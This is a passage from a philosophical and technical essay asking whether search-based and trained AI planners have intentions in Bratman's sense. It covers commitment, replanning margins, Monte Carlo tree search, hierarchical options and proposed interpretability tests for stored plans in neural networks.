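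*PilotRL* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. On BabyAI, a set of simple instruction-following tasks, its trained model succeeded most often, and by the shortest routes, when it updated its plan at every step. Updating every five steps lowered the success rate by about 15 per cent. PilotRL's own method updates at every step, so the comparison may favour that approach. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) points out that it is unclear whether frequent replanning helps planners that make reasoning errors, although people generally expect frequent replanning to help.

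When an agent should replan probably depends more on what it has learned since its last plan than on the number of steps. The web agents in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) replanned once, after exploring the site. Their new plans looked less like the plans people wrote, but the agents completed more of their subgoals.

Errors in estimates can make replanning waste time even if the planning itself takes none. Suppose two of the van's routes take the same time, but every fresh estimate contains a random error. Each new ranking is equally likely to favour either route, so the van switches routes after half of the rankings on average. If it ranks the routes ten more times and takes a minute to turn round at each switch, it loses five minutes on average and gains nothing. Requiring a new route to be better by some margin, as Pollack and Ringuette's v does for holes, would prevent most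 of this loss.

A better planner could avoid the problem without committing to anything, by averaging its estimates over time and adding the minute for turning round to the other route's time. It would then usually stay on its route because staying would rank first. Bratman distinguishes this stability from the kind that interests him. A van that often stays on its route after re-ranking the options would still fit Davidson's picture of intentions as interim reports.

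Re-ranking plans at every step is harder to rely on when preferences change over time. Suppose a robot values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in minutes, and it can earn either 5 points in ten minutes or 8 points in twelve. At the start, the smaller reward is worth 5/11, or about 0.45, and the larger one 8/13, or about 0.62, so the robot plans to wait for the larger. Ten minutes later, the smaller reward is worth 5 and the larger one 8/3, or about 2.7. A robot that re-ranks at that point takes the 5 points, however fast and accurate its planner is, while one that keeps to its plan gets 8. Many reinforcement-learning systems avoid this reversal by reducing a reward's value by the same fraction for every step of delay. People's preferences often reverse, which gives them a reason to commit to plans that a machine with more stable preferences lacks.

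### The porter and the toxin

Even a very fast planner has a reason to commit to its plans when it coordinates with others. At 10:15 the van can take the porter's wasted trip into account when it considers changing its route. But if the clinic knows that the van re-ranks its routes every second, it may never send the porter. Bratman similarly says that people are more willing to arrange lunch with someone they know doesn't readily reconsider, and to go out of their way to keep the arrangement. An agent gets this cooperation by having a reliable habit of keeping to its plans, and can't get it by weighing each case as it arises.

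Bratman thinks that people, too, mostly rely on habit to determine whether they reconsider a plan, because they would get stuck if they stopped to deliberate about whether to deliberate. He therefore assesses stability at two levels. A habit of reconsidering, or of not reconsidering, is reasonable if it helps the person enough over the long run to get what they rationally want. A particular failure to reconsider is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit, even if reconsidering would have led to a better choice.

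The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had objected to theories with this structure in ethics. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has good consequences overall, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would have better ones. Smart called it "superstitious rule-worship" to accept the rule *because* of its consequences and still keep the promise. To avoid a similar charge, Bratman limits what habits can justify. He holds that an agent has to reconsider if it is obvious to her that she would do better to think again, even counting the effort of doing so, and she has no special reason to distrust her own judgement.

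Edward McClennen argued that this gives up too much, using a version of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill but not kill her. A machine checks at midnight whether she has the intention and whether she would go through with it. The money arrives in the morning, before she has to drink. By the afternoon she has every reason not to drink. But if she isn't going to drink, the machine detects this at midnight and she gets nothing. McClennen recommends being a *resolute chooser*, who drinks because people with that policy end up rich. Bratman thinks a reasonable person would reconsider in the afternoon, since drinking would by then obviously bring only illness.

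He conjectures, though, that McClennen's more thorough version of the two-level approach may suit artificial planners. An engineer can compare policies for when to reconsider a plan, pick the one with the best results over time, and build it in. If a resolute policy does best, the machine can keep to its plan even when dropping it would obviously be better. Smart's objection was aimed at a person who justifies a rule by its consequences and then ignores the consequences of following it, whereas here the engineer justifies the policy and the machine only follows it.

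Paglieri and colleagues' training method divides the work in much the same way. After prompting alone had failed to teach models to plan only when necessary, they trained a smaller model, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reward for whole games, minus a penalty for the length of each plan, shaped the model's habit of deciding when to write a new plan, so nobody had to give it a rule for particular cases. After reinforcement learning, the model completed 20 per cent of its plans, up from 16 per cent after the first stage of training. It also dropped plans for good reason more often, 41 per cent against 35.

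Bratman's conjecture depends on the machine not re-evaluating its policy. A Tileworld robot never re-evaluates its margin v. A planner that could predict the results of its own policy and override it would be in the same position as the person with the toxin, and abundant computation makes such a planner easier to build. To let the clinic rely on the van, an engineer would have to stop the van's ranking from overriding its commitment to a route.

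## Does a search algorithm that picks the best plan intend that plan?

Most planners have no component that prevents a new ranking from overturning an earlier decision. Whether such a planner is committed to anything depends on what its program stores between steps. If it stores nothing about the future, its earlier choices can't affect its later ones. If it stores a plan, commitment depends on whether later searches must be consistent with that plan, and whether the plan is partial, leaving details for them to fill in.

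### Driving the whole route

The simplest planner searches once and then carries out the result. Suppose the delivery van computes a list of fourteen turns at the depot and follows it to the clinic without searching again. The list controls what the van does. If we erase it after the third turn, the van has no next turn to make, and if we write in the turns for the tunnel, the van drives to the tunnel. The list also settles the choice between equally good routes, as Ruth's decision to take the seven o'clock flight settled her choice between flights.

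In other respects the list is not much like an intention. It doesn't constrain later searches, because the van doesn't run any, and it already includes every turn, so the van never has to work out the means. Ruth would reconsider her plan if the airline cancelled her flight, but this van would keep following its list until it reached a closed bridge.

When a car leaves its route, a satellite navigation program usually computes a new route to the same destination. The stored destination persists and triggers a new search for means, so it is a better candidate for an intention than the list of turns. It is also partial, since it fixes the end and leaves the route open. People also adopt plans that others give them, so the destination could still be an intention even though the driver entered it. But the program stores only one destination at a time, so it has no other plans that the destination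 must be consistent with.

### Eight hundred simulations for one move

Game-playing programs search again at every turn. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose branches are moves, and it grows the tree by running simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four steps. The program follows branches from the current position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree (selection), and adds that position (expansion). A neural network then estimates the result of the game from there (evaluation), and the program uses the estimate to update the average value of every move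 along the path (backup).

AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, replaces the rules of the game with a model it has learned. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule by which it selects branches. At each position it follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the move so far, and P(a) is the probability that the network gave it before any search. n(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is about 1.25 when N is small. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has 80 of them, an average of 0.6 and a probability of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.68. Move B has 15, an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, so it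 scores about 0.73. The next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average, because the rule favours moves that the program has examined less.

In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. It then picked a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations had tried each one, so it often didn't play the most-tried move. In matches, it searched for up to a minute and played the most-tried move. In both cases, the search returns only probabilities for the next move. The search tree contains whole lines of play, and Silver and colleagues print the line that the search favoured from each of twelve popular chess openings. But the program doesn't adopt that line, because on its next turn it searches again and may choose a different move.

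MuZero starts each search from its recent observations, which for Atari video games are the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions. This input doesn't include what the previous search favoured doing next. When Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on Atari, it searched on every fourth frame and repeated the chosen action until the next search, so it was committed to each action for about a fifteenth of a second.

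Receding-horizon planners such as PlaNet, the system that learned its own model, work the same way outside games. They compute a whole plan, execute only its first step and then plan again. PlaNet's plans are incomplete in a different way from Ruth's. They specify every action up to a fixed horizon and nothing beyond it, whereas people often settle something distant and leave the near future open. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who has decided to fly to Paris for the next Olympics but has no plans for next week.

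### Two targets

A planner can behave consistently without storing a plan. Suppose a robot stands midway between two targets, each five steps away and worth 10 points, and loses 1 point per step. Either target would net 5 points, so a tie-breaking rule sends the robot left. After one step, it is four steps from the left target and six from the right, so the net values are 6 and 4. If it plans again from scratch, it chooses left again. After another step, the values are 7 and 3. A robot that computes the best plan exactly after every step will therefore go all the way to the left target.

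This robot recalculates its direction at every step, and it keeps choosing left because each step left makes left a better choice. To an onlooker it seems to have made up its mind, but this kind of persistence does not amount to commitment.

An error in the estimates can show the difference. Suppose that after the first step the robot overrates the right target by 2.5 points. Its estimates are then 6 for left and 6.5 for right, so the replanner turns round. A second robot stores "left" as its target and switches only for a gain of more than 1 point. The apparent gain is only 0.5, so it keeps going left. It would still switch to a new target with a net value of 9, because the gain would be 3.

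We can also return both robots to the midpoint after their first step, with the two targets again worth 5 each. The committed robot still has "left" in its memory, so it goes left again. The replanner is in the same state as at the start, so it uses its tie-breaking rule. If the rule picks at random, the replanner goes right half the time. If the rule always picks left, both robots go left and the test doesn't separate them. In that case, we could add a temporary bonus on the right so that both robots start in that direction, then remove the bonus and return them to the midpoint. The committed robot would continue right and the replanner would go left.

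Cheng and colleagues ran much the same test on people. Fifty students steered a figure across a grid to either of two equally good restaurants, with instructions to take as few steps as possible. They knew random drift would sometimes push the figure off course. On the last trial, the program instead moved the figure nearer to the other restaurant as soon as a student stepped towards one. Thirty-five of the 50 still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. In 50 simulated runs, a planner that maximised expected value never did. In a second experiment, the push left the figure equally far from both restaurants. Nineteen of 20 people kept to their first choice, while the planner did so in 11 of 20 simulated runs.

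On the earlier trials, where the drift really was random, the students reached their original restaurant 96 per cent of the time and the simulated planner 92 per cent. The planner had no stored target, but it looked almost as persistent as the students because a random push seldom made the other restaurant the better choice.

People also gave up options they could have kept without taking a longer path. At some crossroads, one path led to a single restaurant and an equally short one kept both within reach. After four steps, people took the path to the single restaurant about 86 per cent of the time, while the simulated planner favoured neither path. When the crossroads came at the start, people in an online version more often kept both restaurants within reach. Cheng and colleagues doubt that saving mental effort fully explains this, since some of the maps were so simple that planning again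 would have been easy. They suggest that people are used to making their intentions readable to others, and do so even when alone.

These experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show how people store a choice. A planner could produce similar results by penalizing itself for abandoning a target. But to apply the penalty, it would have to keep a record of which target it was pursuing, and that record would function as a commitment.

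### When the program keeps its old search

Programs that reuse old searches to save time fall between the robot that stores a target and the one that stores nothing. Monte Carlo tree search usually discards its tree after each decision, according to *Geometry-Aware MCTS for Extremal Problems in Combinatorial Geometry* (2026), but it can keep the part below the move it made and continue from there. *mctx-az*, an extension of a DeepMind software library, adds this feature and describes it as one that AlphaZero used.

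Suppose a chess program makes a move and the opponent replies as expected. The search tree from the program's previous turn already holds 250 simulations of a rook move and 100 of a bishop move from this position. The program now runs 800 more, 340 of the rook move and 460 of the bishop move. If it adds the old counts to the new ones, it plays the rook move, which leads by 590 to 560. If it had discarded the old tree and the new simulations had divided in the same way, it would have played the bishop move.

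*Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing* (2024) describes a way to weaken this effect. In games that involve chance, some old results concern situations that didn't arise, so the program multiplies all old scores and counts by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the bishop move wins by 510 to 465. A factor of 0 erases the numbers but keeps the shape of the tree.

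Reusing a tree is a borderline case because it lets earlier thinking guide later action, which is one of the main reasons Bratman gives for having intentions. But the old simulations count as evidence on a question that is still open. The selection rule favours moves that have had fewer simulations, which works against the rook move's head start. Schrittwieser and colleagues point out that this kind of search converges on the best policy as it continues, so with enough new simulations the old ones stop mattering. By contrast, the committed robot's margin of 1 point stays the same however long the robot searches.

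Reuse can have a stronger effect in receding-horizon planning. To save time, a program can start from the unexecuted part of its last plan and look only for small improvements. Suppose the last plan took a robot left round a pillar. No small change turns this into a plan for going right, so the robot may keep left even after the right side becomes shorter. The old plan keeps some options out of consideration, as a compatibility filter does, but it excludes them because the search is too narrow to find them, whether or not they conflict with anything. With a wider search, the robot would find the route on the right and switch to it at once.

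### Sub-policies that run until they stop

Hierarchical agents routinely store a choice. A top level chooses among sub-policies, such as "go through the north door" or "dock at the charger", and the chosen sub-policy picks individual movements until its stopping condition is met. Researchers call these sub-policies *options*, and Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave a standard account of them in 1999.

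Between steps, the agent stores which sub-policy is running. This constrains what it does next, because the top level makes no new choice until the sub-policy stops. The stored choice is also a partial plan, since the agent has settled on going through the door but not on its exact path. If there is a box in the way, the sub-policy can steer round it. Ruth similarly settled on her flight before working out how to get to the airport.

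The agent's commitment depends on the stopping condition. If the sub-policy stops only when the robot is through the door or the door turns out to be locked, the agent resembles Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent. If it stops after ten steps regardless, the agent commits only to running it for a fixed time, as with MuZero's repeated actions in Atari games. A designer could also make it stop as soon as another sub-policy scores higher. The top level would then have to compare all the sub-policies at every step, so the agent would be a replanner, and its current sub-policy would only be a label for whichever one scored highest.

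Even a well-designed hierarchical agent may lack a compatibility filter, since a hierarchy doesn't by itself make the agent check a new sub-policy against its other plans. *Intentions in Means-End Planning* (Geib, 1992) proposes a planner that makes such checks. In Geib's example, a robot has to pick up block A, which is under block B. Most planners of the time would first move B to the table, because their programmers had specified that a block can be picked up only if nothing is on top of it. A person might also lift both blocks together, or pull A out sideways. Geib removes the built-in condition and lets the robot's other intentions determine which methods are acceptable. If the robot intends not to break anything, it can't pull A out, however much time that would save, because B might fall.

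### Reading intentions off a policy

Asking what a planner stores between steps might be unnecessary if an optimal policy already contained intentions. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, describes a problem by its possible states, the available actions, the probabilities of their results, and the rewards. Its solution is a policy that assigns an action to every state. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) shows how to convert between such policies and the plans of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

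They take an intention to be a state that the agent has committed to bringing about, and call a sequence of actions for reaching it an *i-plan*. Suppose an i-plan takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, by actions a₁, a₂ and so on. It *obeys* a policy π if, at every step i,

aᵢ = π(sᵢ₋₁)

Simari and Parsons argue that if a BDI agent always chooses the best intention and the best plan for achieving it, and breaks ties in the same order as the optimal policy, its plans always prescribe the same actions as that policy. These are demanding assumptions. To choose the best intention, the agent has to weigh the cost of reaching a state and the chance of success before it has worked out how to get there.

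To extract a plan from a policy, the method starts at the agent's current state and follows the policy, assuming each action has its most likely result. It stops at a local maximum, a state with a higher value than the states around it. That state is the intention, and the path to it is the i-plan. For the robot one step left of the midpoint, the policy prescribes four steps left, so its intention is to reach the left target.

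In the other direction, they number the steps of a plan 1, 2, and so on, and multiply each number by how much the plan is worth to get that step's value. Steps outside the plan get 0. An agent that always follows rising values will then carry out the plan. A standard algorithm spreads the values to the remaining states, so that an agent that strays can find its way back.

The mapping relates behaviour to plans, but it doesn't show that an agent following a policy is committed to those plans. If we move the replanning robot to the right of the midpoint, the same procedure extracts an intention to reach the right target. The robot hasn't given up an earlier intention, because it never stored one. Simari and Parsons call a policy built from a BDI agent's plans a "snapshot", which may no longer be valid if the agent changes its intention. They can turn the whole agent into one policy by working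 out what it would decide in every state, but this leaves out the effect of decisions the agent has already made.

At the midpoint, the committed robot goes left if it had already settled on the left target and right if it had settled on the right one. No policy that depends only on the robot's position can do this. A policy that also depends on a stored target can, but then the stored target holds the commitment. If the scores are exact and nothing outside the robot depends on the stored target, an optimal policy needs it only to break ties. If somebody else has relied on the stored target, as the clinic did when it sent a porter, it can affect which action is best.

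Engineers still have a reason to build agents that store intentions, because optimal policies are hard to compute. In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons count the states in a simplified Tileworld, a grid game in which a robot fills holes. Because each square may or may not have a hole, a four-by-four grid has about a million states and a seven-by-seven grid has about 10¹⁶. Approximate policies beat the BDI agent on the seven-by-seven grid, but the BDI agent did better on a twenty-by-twenty grid.

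### Is the rest of the plan settled?

The selected plan is arguably an intention even if the system doesn't store it, because it controls the present action and organises the means to an end. A chess program may sacrifice a knight because its search has found a checkmate several moves later, and the sacrifice makes sense only as part of that plan. Being chosen by ranking doesn't disqualify a plan, since *Planning Agents* describes people as adopting plans by comparing their expected values. If the world is predictable, the search is exact and the system breaks ties consistently, the remaining steps of the best plan are still best after the first one. A system that replans after each step will then carry out the plan it selected at the start.

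However, the system only ever settles on the first step. The later steps help it choose that step but don't commit it to any later action, so they work like forecasts. A chess program's search tree also contains the opponent's replies, with the same kinds of averages and counts as the program's own moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in such games the program can model the opponent by using its own policy with the roles reversed. The opponent's replies are part of the plan that justifies the sacrifice, but nobody would say that the program intends them.

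For MuZero, the comparison with forecasts is almost literal. Schrittwieser and colleagues train the network so that the policy it predicts for a point several steps ahead matches the result of the search MuZero runs when it gets there. MuZero is predicting its own later choices, much as Ruth, while still making up her mind, might have predicted that she would fly on Sunday.

The argument against is stronger for later steps. The argument in favour explains why the program gives up the knight, and it supports saying that the program does so in order to reach checkmate. But that claim is about what the program is doing now, so it doesn't show that the program has settled on any particular later move.

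Definitions of intention that require no commitment would count nearly all of these systems as intending something. The persistent-goal definition and Bratman's theory give more varied results. The table's results for the persistent-goal definition depend on the assumption that each system's model and scores count as beliefs and goals.

| System | As a persistent goal | On Bratman's theory |
|---|---|---|
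| Route-finder that follows its whole list | It intends the turns | A weak case: the list settles and controls, but the system can't reconsider or look for means |
| Tree search or receding-horizon planner that starts afresh | It intends later steps only if its new searches happen to keep choosing them | It is settled on the present step at most |
| The same planners reusing old results | The same | Borderline |
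| Robot with a stored target and a margin for switching | It intends the target unless it later switches to a better one | It has a simple intention to reach the target, without a filter for other plans |
| Hierarchical agent | It intends the sub-policy's end if it stops only on success or impossibility | The strongest case here, and stronger still with a compatibility filter |

The persistent-goal definition depends on what an agent goes on to do, so it gives an odd result for the two robots. If nothing disturbs the replanner, it has the goal of reaching the left target until it gets there, so by the definition it intended to reach that target all along, even though it stored nothing. The committed robot did store the left target, but if it switches to the new target worth 9, the definition implies that it never intended to reach the left one.

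Like the van, which kept its goal of delivering the parcel when it changed route, AlphaZero can change its line of play at every move and still have the goal of winning, because that goal is built into how it scores positions. But Silver and colleagues had it resign matches when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 per cent. Taken literally, the definition implies that AlphaZero never intended to win, because it would resign while it still had a chance.

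## How would commitment, means-end coherence and replanning show up in a trained network?

Engineers can look up what AlphaZero stores between moves because people wrote its search. A learned planner's algorithm comes from training, so any intention it has would not be labelled in the network. To look for one, researchers have to turn each role that intentions play into a prediction about what the network will do when someone changes its situation or its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). They have run some of these tests, at least in part, and the rest are proposals.

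Suppose a trained recurrent network drives the van to the clinic. A recurrent network passes some of its activations from each step to the next. A network that passed nothing on and received only the present scene as input could not keep a plan, so it would have to work out its route again at every step. Language models can carry a plan forward in the text they have already written and in stored activations.

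### What does the network carry forward?

A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a specified piece of information from activations, to predict from the van's carried activations whether it will take the bridge or the tunnel. Success is a sign of a stored plan only if the probe does better than one that sees only the camera picture, since a van pointing at the bridge will probably cross it. Also predicting where the van will go after the clinic would be stronger evidence. In an early version of their navigation study, Cheng and colleagues list signs of intention that they saw only in people, including planning the next goal before finishing the current one.

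Next, the researcher erases the plan by setting its activations to zero, and lets the network recompute what it can from the present scene. If the van drives as well as before, the network wasn't using the stored plan. If it drives worse, damage of any kind could be the cause, so the researcher also has to erase the same amount of other information for comparison. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on a Sokoban network. Erasing 37 groups of plan activations lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for 37 other groups.

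Even if erasing the plan lowers performance, the network may not have been committed to it. The network may just need several steps to work out a route again, as a chess program does after discarding its old search tree. The researcher can check this by letting the van wait until the network has finished replanning. If two routes are equally good, a van that has lost a commitment should then sometimes choose the one it had not planned to take.

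Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, ran an erasing test on an agent that used a language model to play video games. Ordinary program code stored the agent's plan outside the model. The agent never abandoned its plan when this store was switched on, but did so at practically every step when it was switched off. The study is very small. The result comes from one game and two usable runs without the store, and the agent didn't complete a level in any of the project's 52 runs. The result is also close to being built in, because Arjmandi compared the agent with the plan that the full system would have adopted, which the agent without the store never saw. So the store steers the agent, but we learn little about whether the language model would keep to a plan by itself.

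### How much better must a new option be?

The robot with a stored target switched only for a gain of more than 1 point, because its designer had chosen that margin. In a trained network, somebody has to measure it. Suppose the van is on its way to the bridge. The researcher copies the network and clears the copy's carried activations. The original and the fresh copy now have the same weights, the same position and the same view of the traffic. Over many trials, the researcher makes the tunnel faster and faster. If the fresh copy takes the tunnel once it saves 1 minute and the original only once it saves 4, then

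margin due to commitment = 4 − 1 = 3 minutes

The 1 minute accounts for anything that affects both, such as a general bias towards bridges. A margin of zero would count against commitment. So would a margin that disappears when both have more time to plan, because the effect of old search results disappears in the same way. The van must also be able to abandon its plan. If it heads for the bridge after detecting that the bridge has closed, its state is more like a compulsion than an intention.

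Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, proves in a mathematical model that keeping such a margin can be the best policy. An agent that is penalized for every revision should sometimes continue with a plan it would never choose if it were starting afresh, which Tewari calls *commitment hysteresis*. In the same model, if replanning carries no penalty, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that others depend on it. One could therefore train two networks, only one of them with a porter who turns up just for vans that keep to their announced routes, and test whether that network develops the larger margin.

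The fresh copy is an imperfect control because a network that has never started a journey halfway may behave strangely with its memory cleared. Another control uses two vans at the same junction with the same view, one bound for the bridge and one for the tunnel. Swapping their entire internal states would automatically swap their routes, because nothing else differs between them. The researcher can instead swap just the activations in which the probe found the route. If the vans then keep their old routes, the probe has found a trace of the choice but not what keeps each van on its route.

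### Closing the bridge

To test for means-end coherence, a researcher can remove a means and leave the end unchanged. Suppose a trained network is driving a van to a clinic, and the bridge on its route closes. If the network still has the clinic as its end, it should find the route through the tunnel before the van passes the turning. It doesn't need a new route as soon as it learns of the closure, because its plan can be partial. But driving up to the barrier or setting off for a different address counts against means-end coherence.

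A van could pass this test with a rule of thumb such as "if the bridge is closed, take the tunnel", so the test must use a kind of blockage that never came up in training. Bush and colleagues examined their Sokoban network in levels where walls appear and disappear, but they give examples rather than a success rate. It would also help to tempt the van when the bridge closes, by offering a delivery to a pharmacy that is now worth slightly more than reaching the clinic by the tunnel. A fresh copy would go to the pharmacy, but a van that has settled on the clinic should look for another way there.

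Another test keeps the end but makes the means unnecessary. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way through small grids. In some, a locked door blocked the path, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

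The key attracted the model even in grids where it had no use for it, which counts against the conclusion, suggested by the locked-door grids, that the model went for the key purely as a means. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. However, in the grids without a door the key was useless from the start. A closer test of whether the model drops a means it has adopted once it no longer needs it would be to open the door while the model is on its way to the key, but nobody did this.

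### Two deliveries at ten o'clock

To test consistency, the researcher gives the van two parcels, one due at the clinic at ten and the other at the station at ten. The van can deliver either on time, but not both. If the network keeps both plans in full until one fails, or drives a little towards each in turn, it lacks the consistency that Bratman requires.

If one plan fades before the van sets off, the two plans have at least competed. Taufeeque and colleagues found this kind of competition in their Sokoban network, where stronger pieces of a path suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. But competition needn't involve Bratman's filter, which gives a plan priority *because* the agent has adopted it. To test for a filter, we can vary the order of the offers. In half of the trials, the van receives the clinic offer first, has time to settle on it while parked, and then receives the station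 offer. In the other half, the order is reversed. A van that only ranks the parcels will pick the same one in both cases, while a van with a filter will favour the first one offered unless the later one is worth much more. This test is a proposal, and it would also suit language models.

A network may keep traces of a plan it rejected even after it has settled on another. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss work by Williams on language models that write rhyming couplets. A model that seems to have settled on "hat" as its last word often writes a line that would also suit "cat". Williams thinks the influence of "cat" on the line fits badly with commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people also plan this way, carrying out plan A in a way that keeps plan B available.

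If "cat" is a fallback ending for the couplet, the model should switch to it when the researcher rules out "hat", but a slight push towards "cat" should make no difference while "hat" still works. If a slight push changes the ending, the model hadn't settled on "hat".

### Repairing a plan or starting afresh

When a plan breaks, an agent can patch it or make a new one. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared the two in designed planners and found that patching preserved more of the old plan. In one set of their runs, according to Tewari, repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66 per cent. Their measure of the distance between an old plan π and a new plan π′ counts the actions that are in one but not in the other:

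D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Here π \ π′ stands for the actions in π that π′ lacks, and an action that occurs twice counts twice.

In *Optimally stable plan repair*, Saetti and Scala (2025) describe an agent that has a seven-move plan for reaching a key and finds a wall in its way after the first move. The best fresh plan takes six moves. Five of them are new, and six of the seven old moves are dropped, so its distance from the old plan is 5 + 6 = 11. The agent could instead go round the wall and rejoin its old path. This takes eight moves, four of them new, and drops three old ones, so the distance is 4 + 3 = 7. The repaired plan is two moves longer than the fresh one but closer to the original.

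To use the measure on a trained network, the researcher reads the network's plan before and after the wall appears, and the plan of a fresh copy that starts at the wall. If the original chooses the plan at distance 7 and the fresh copy chooses the one at distance 11, the old plan has influenced the new one. If both choose the same plan, a short distance is not evidence of repair, because the best new plan may resemble the old one. This comparison is also a proposal, and it depends on how well the researcher can read the plans.

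Replacing a whole plan is sometimes sensible, even for a committed agent. Tewari calculates that if each of seven actions depends on the one before it and one of them fails at random, the agent has to recheck four actions on average. After that much damage, making a new plan may well take less work than repairing the old one. Replacing the whole plan is therefore evidence against commitment only when the damage was slight.

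It also matters whether anyone relies on the old plan. In the wall example, repair takes two extra moves and avoids four changes to the plan. Suppose each change is as bad for other people as σ extra moves are for the agent. Ignoring the computation required, repair is worthwhile if 4σ > 2, or σ > 0.5. If a network was trained where σ is zero, we can infer little from its choice of the shorter plan about whether it can keep to a plan when others depend on it.

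This distance ignores order, so "A, then B" and "B, then A" are at distance zero. *Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009) accounts for order by finding the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order, counting the actions left over in each, and dividing that count by the total number of actions in both plans. The swapped plans then differ by (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. Neither measure distinguishes ends from means. A van that switches from the bridge to the tunnel changes nearly every turn but keeps its destination, so the researcher should measure the distance between destinations separately from the distance between turns.

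### Double glazing on the quay

The van wakes the residents as it drives along the quay. To find out whether this is only a side effect, the researcher prevents it without affecting the delivery, for example by fitting the houses with double glazing. If the van drives on as before, that is evidence that it didn't intend to wake anyone. If it slows down outside the houses and sounds its horn until the lights come on, it was aiming to wake them. The same reasoning applies to the man whose parked car blocks the road. If he sleeps through the horn and the van tries nothing else, that is evidence that waking him wasn't the van's means of getting past.

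A van that does nothing may have failed to detect the change, so the researcher must first establish that the network detects whether people are awake. Training can also turn a side effect into an aim: if successful deliveries always woke people, a network could come to seek the waking for its own sake, as the maze agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagine could come to seek red objects. This test is also a proposal. The grids with useless keys come closest to it, but a key is normally a means, and nobody removed an effect that the agent was causing.

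### Reading a plan and rewriting it

Several of these tests rely on probes, and a successful probe is weaker evidence than it looks. The probe may be working out the route itself from the van's position and destination. Even if the network does represent the route, it may not use it. Keeping the probe small and comparing it with one that sees only the raw input helps with the first problem but not the second.

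Arghal and colleagues found that information can be readable in a place where changing it has no effect. They trained a decoder to read the language model's next ten moves from its activations. After the model had reasoned about the grid, the decoder got the next move right 66.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. From activations recorded before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent by chance. They then replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions their probes had read, did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain other positions. These replacements altered the locations of the agent or the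 goal, not the plan itself.

If a researcher replaces "bridge" with "tunnel" in the stored plan and the van takes the tunnel, the plan affects what the van does. Reading the plan with a probe couldn't establish this. If the van still takes the bridge, either the plan isn't stored where the probe indicated or it doesn't control the van. Bush and colleagues rewrote plans this way in their Sokoban network and used random changes of similar size as a control, since any large disturbance might alter behaviour.

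Altering a network's activations can change its behaviour without changing a plan. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the most reliable way to change the next move was to alter activations that hold only that move. Suppose instead that a network is driving a van. A single change to its activations at the depot would be better evidence of a plan if it led the van to a particular tunnel ten minutes later, with no further intervention, and the van found its way around a blocked street to get there.

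### Can evidence from inside stand alone?

Friedman and Duede criticise a common method in research on language models, which is to list the features of a belief, a desire or an intention and then look inside the model for something that has them. They object that different states can share the features that a probe picks up. For example, believing something is different from *accepting* it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A driver may accept that a bridge is icy because a crash would be terrible, without believing that it is. Acceptance varies with the stakes, whereas belief follows the evidence, so one has to watch the person in situations with different stakes to tell them apart. A probe trained to sort true sentences from false ones wouldn't detect the difference.

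Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had been applying electrical signals that covered the whole fish. By watching fish catch prey, they found that such wide signals mostly come from other fish and that prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that research on language models should likewise start from behaviour in varied settings. They also call for *severe* tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Erasing the plan and measuring the drop in performance is not a severe test of commitment, because a network that stores half-finished calculations would also perform worse. Reversing the order of the two deliveries is a more severe test, since a system that only ranks its options should fail it.

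Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a plan is stored or recomputed. The intention quotient in *Towards Responsible AI* would presumably be high both for the robot with a stored target and for the robot that chose again at every step. Returning both robots to the midpoint can distinguish them, but it shows only that one has stored something. That could be a target or a set of old search results, and finding out which requires looking inside the robot or erasing what it stored.

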